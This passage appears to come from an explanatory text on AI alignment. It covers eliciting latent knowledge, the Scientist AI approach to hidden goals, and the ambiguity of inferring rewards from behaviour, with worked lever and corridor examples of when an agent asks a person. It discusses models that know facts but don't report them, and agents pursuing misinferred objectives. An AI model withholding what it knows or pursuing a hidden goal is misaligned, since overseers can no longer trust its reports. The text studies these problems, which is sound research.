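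In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The model may contain the information that the shed is empty, but its training doesn't ensure that it will report this.

Scientist AI addresses the problem by separating claims from facts. Its data would record that a person wrote "the cows are in the shed", and the model would treat the cows' presence as one possible cause of that claim. Their presence could also explain the camera image and the weight on the shed floor. A theory without the cows would need a separate explanation for each observation, so the preference for short theories should favour the one that includes them. If a photograph then covered the lens, the weight on the floor would contradict the image.

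This argument is weaker when the evidence is less varied. If every record depends on the same camera, a theory about images alone may be just as short and fit just as well. Bengio and colleagues expect factual causes to dominate, but they describe this as a premise that needs testing. They also acknowledge that the problem is "not fully resolved", because a network may have beliefs that it can't express as statements. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't require a complete solution, since a hidden goal would still have to distort many safety-related predictions.

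### Inferring objectives from behaviour

When an objective is hard to write down, designers can try to infer it from what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, are compatible with several reward functions. Joar Skalse and other researchers catalogued many of these ambiguities in 2023.

For example, suppose a lever opens a gate half the time. One reward function gives 1 point for every pull, while another gives 2 points if the gate opens and nothing if it doesn't. Both average 1 point per pull, so any given strategy earns the same average reward under either function, and watching an expert use the lever can't reveal which one the expert has in mind. If the lever breaks, only the first function still rewards pulling it. A robot that had inferred that function would keep pulling the broken lever, even if its world model correctly predicted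 that the gate would stay shut.

One response is to have the agent keep several candidate objectives and ask a person when those objectives imply different actions. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the interaction as a game in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. The AI therefore has a reason to seek and follow the person's feedback.

The ten-cell corridor shows when asking is worthwhile. In the new level, with the coin to the agent's left, going right earns 0.59 if the goal is the right end, and going left earns 0.73 if the goal is the coin. Suppose the agent gives these goals probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a question costs 0.05:

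| Choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Go right | 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.47 |
| Go left | 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.15 |
| Ask, then go the right way | 0.47 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.57 |

The agent should therefore ask. In the training levels, both goals require it to go right, so a question would only cost it 0.05.

Designers can also look for such disagreements before deploying an agent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. But the method can only compare the candidates it has. If "reach the coin" isn't among them, the agent has no basis for asking about the coin and goes right.
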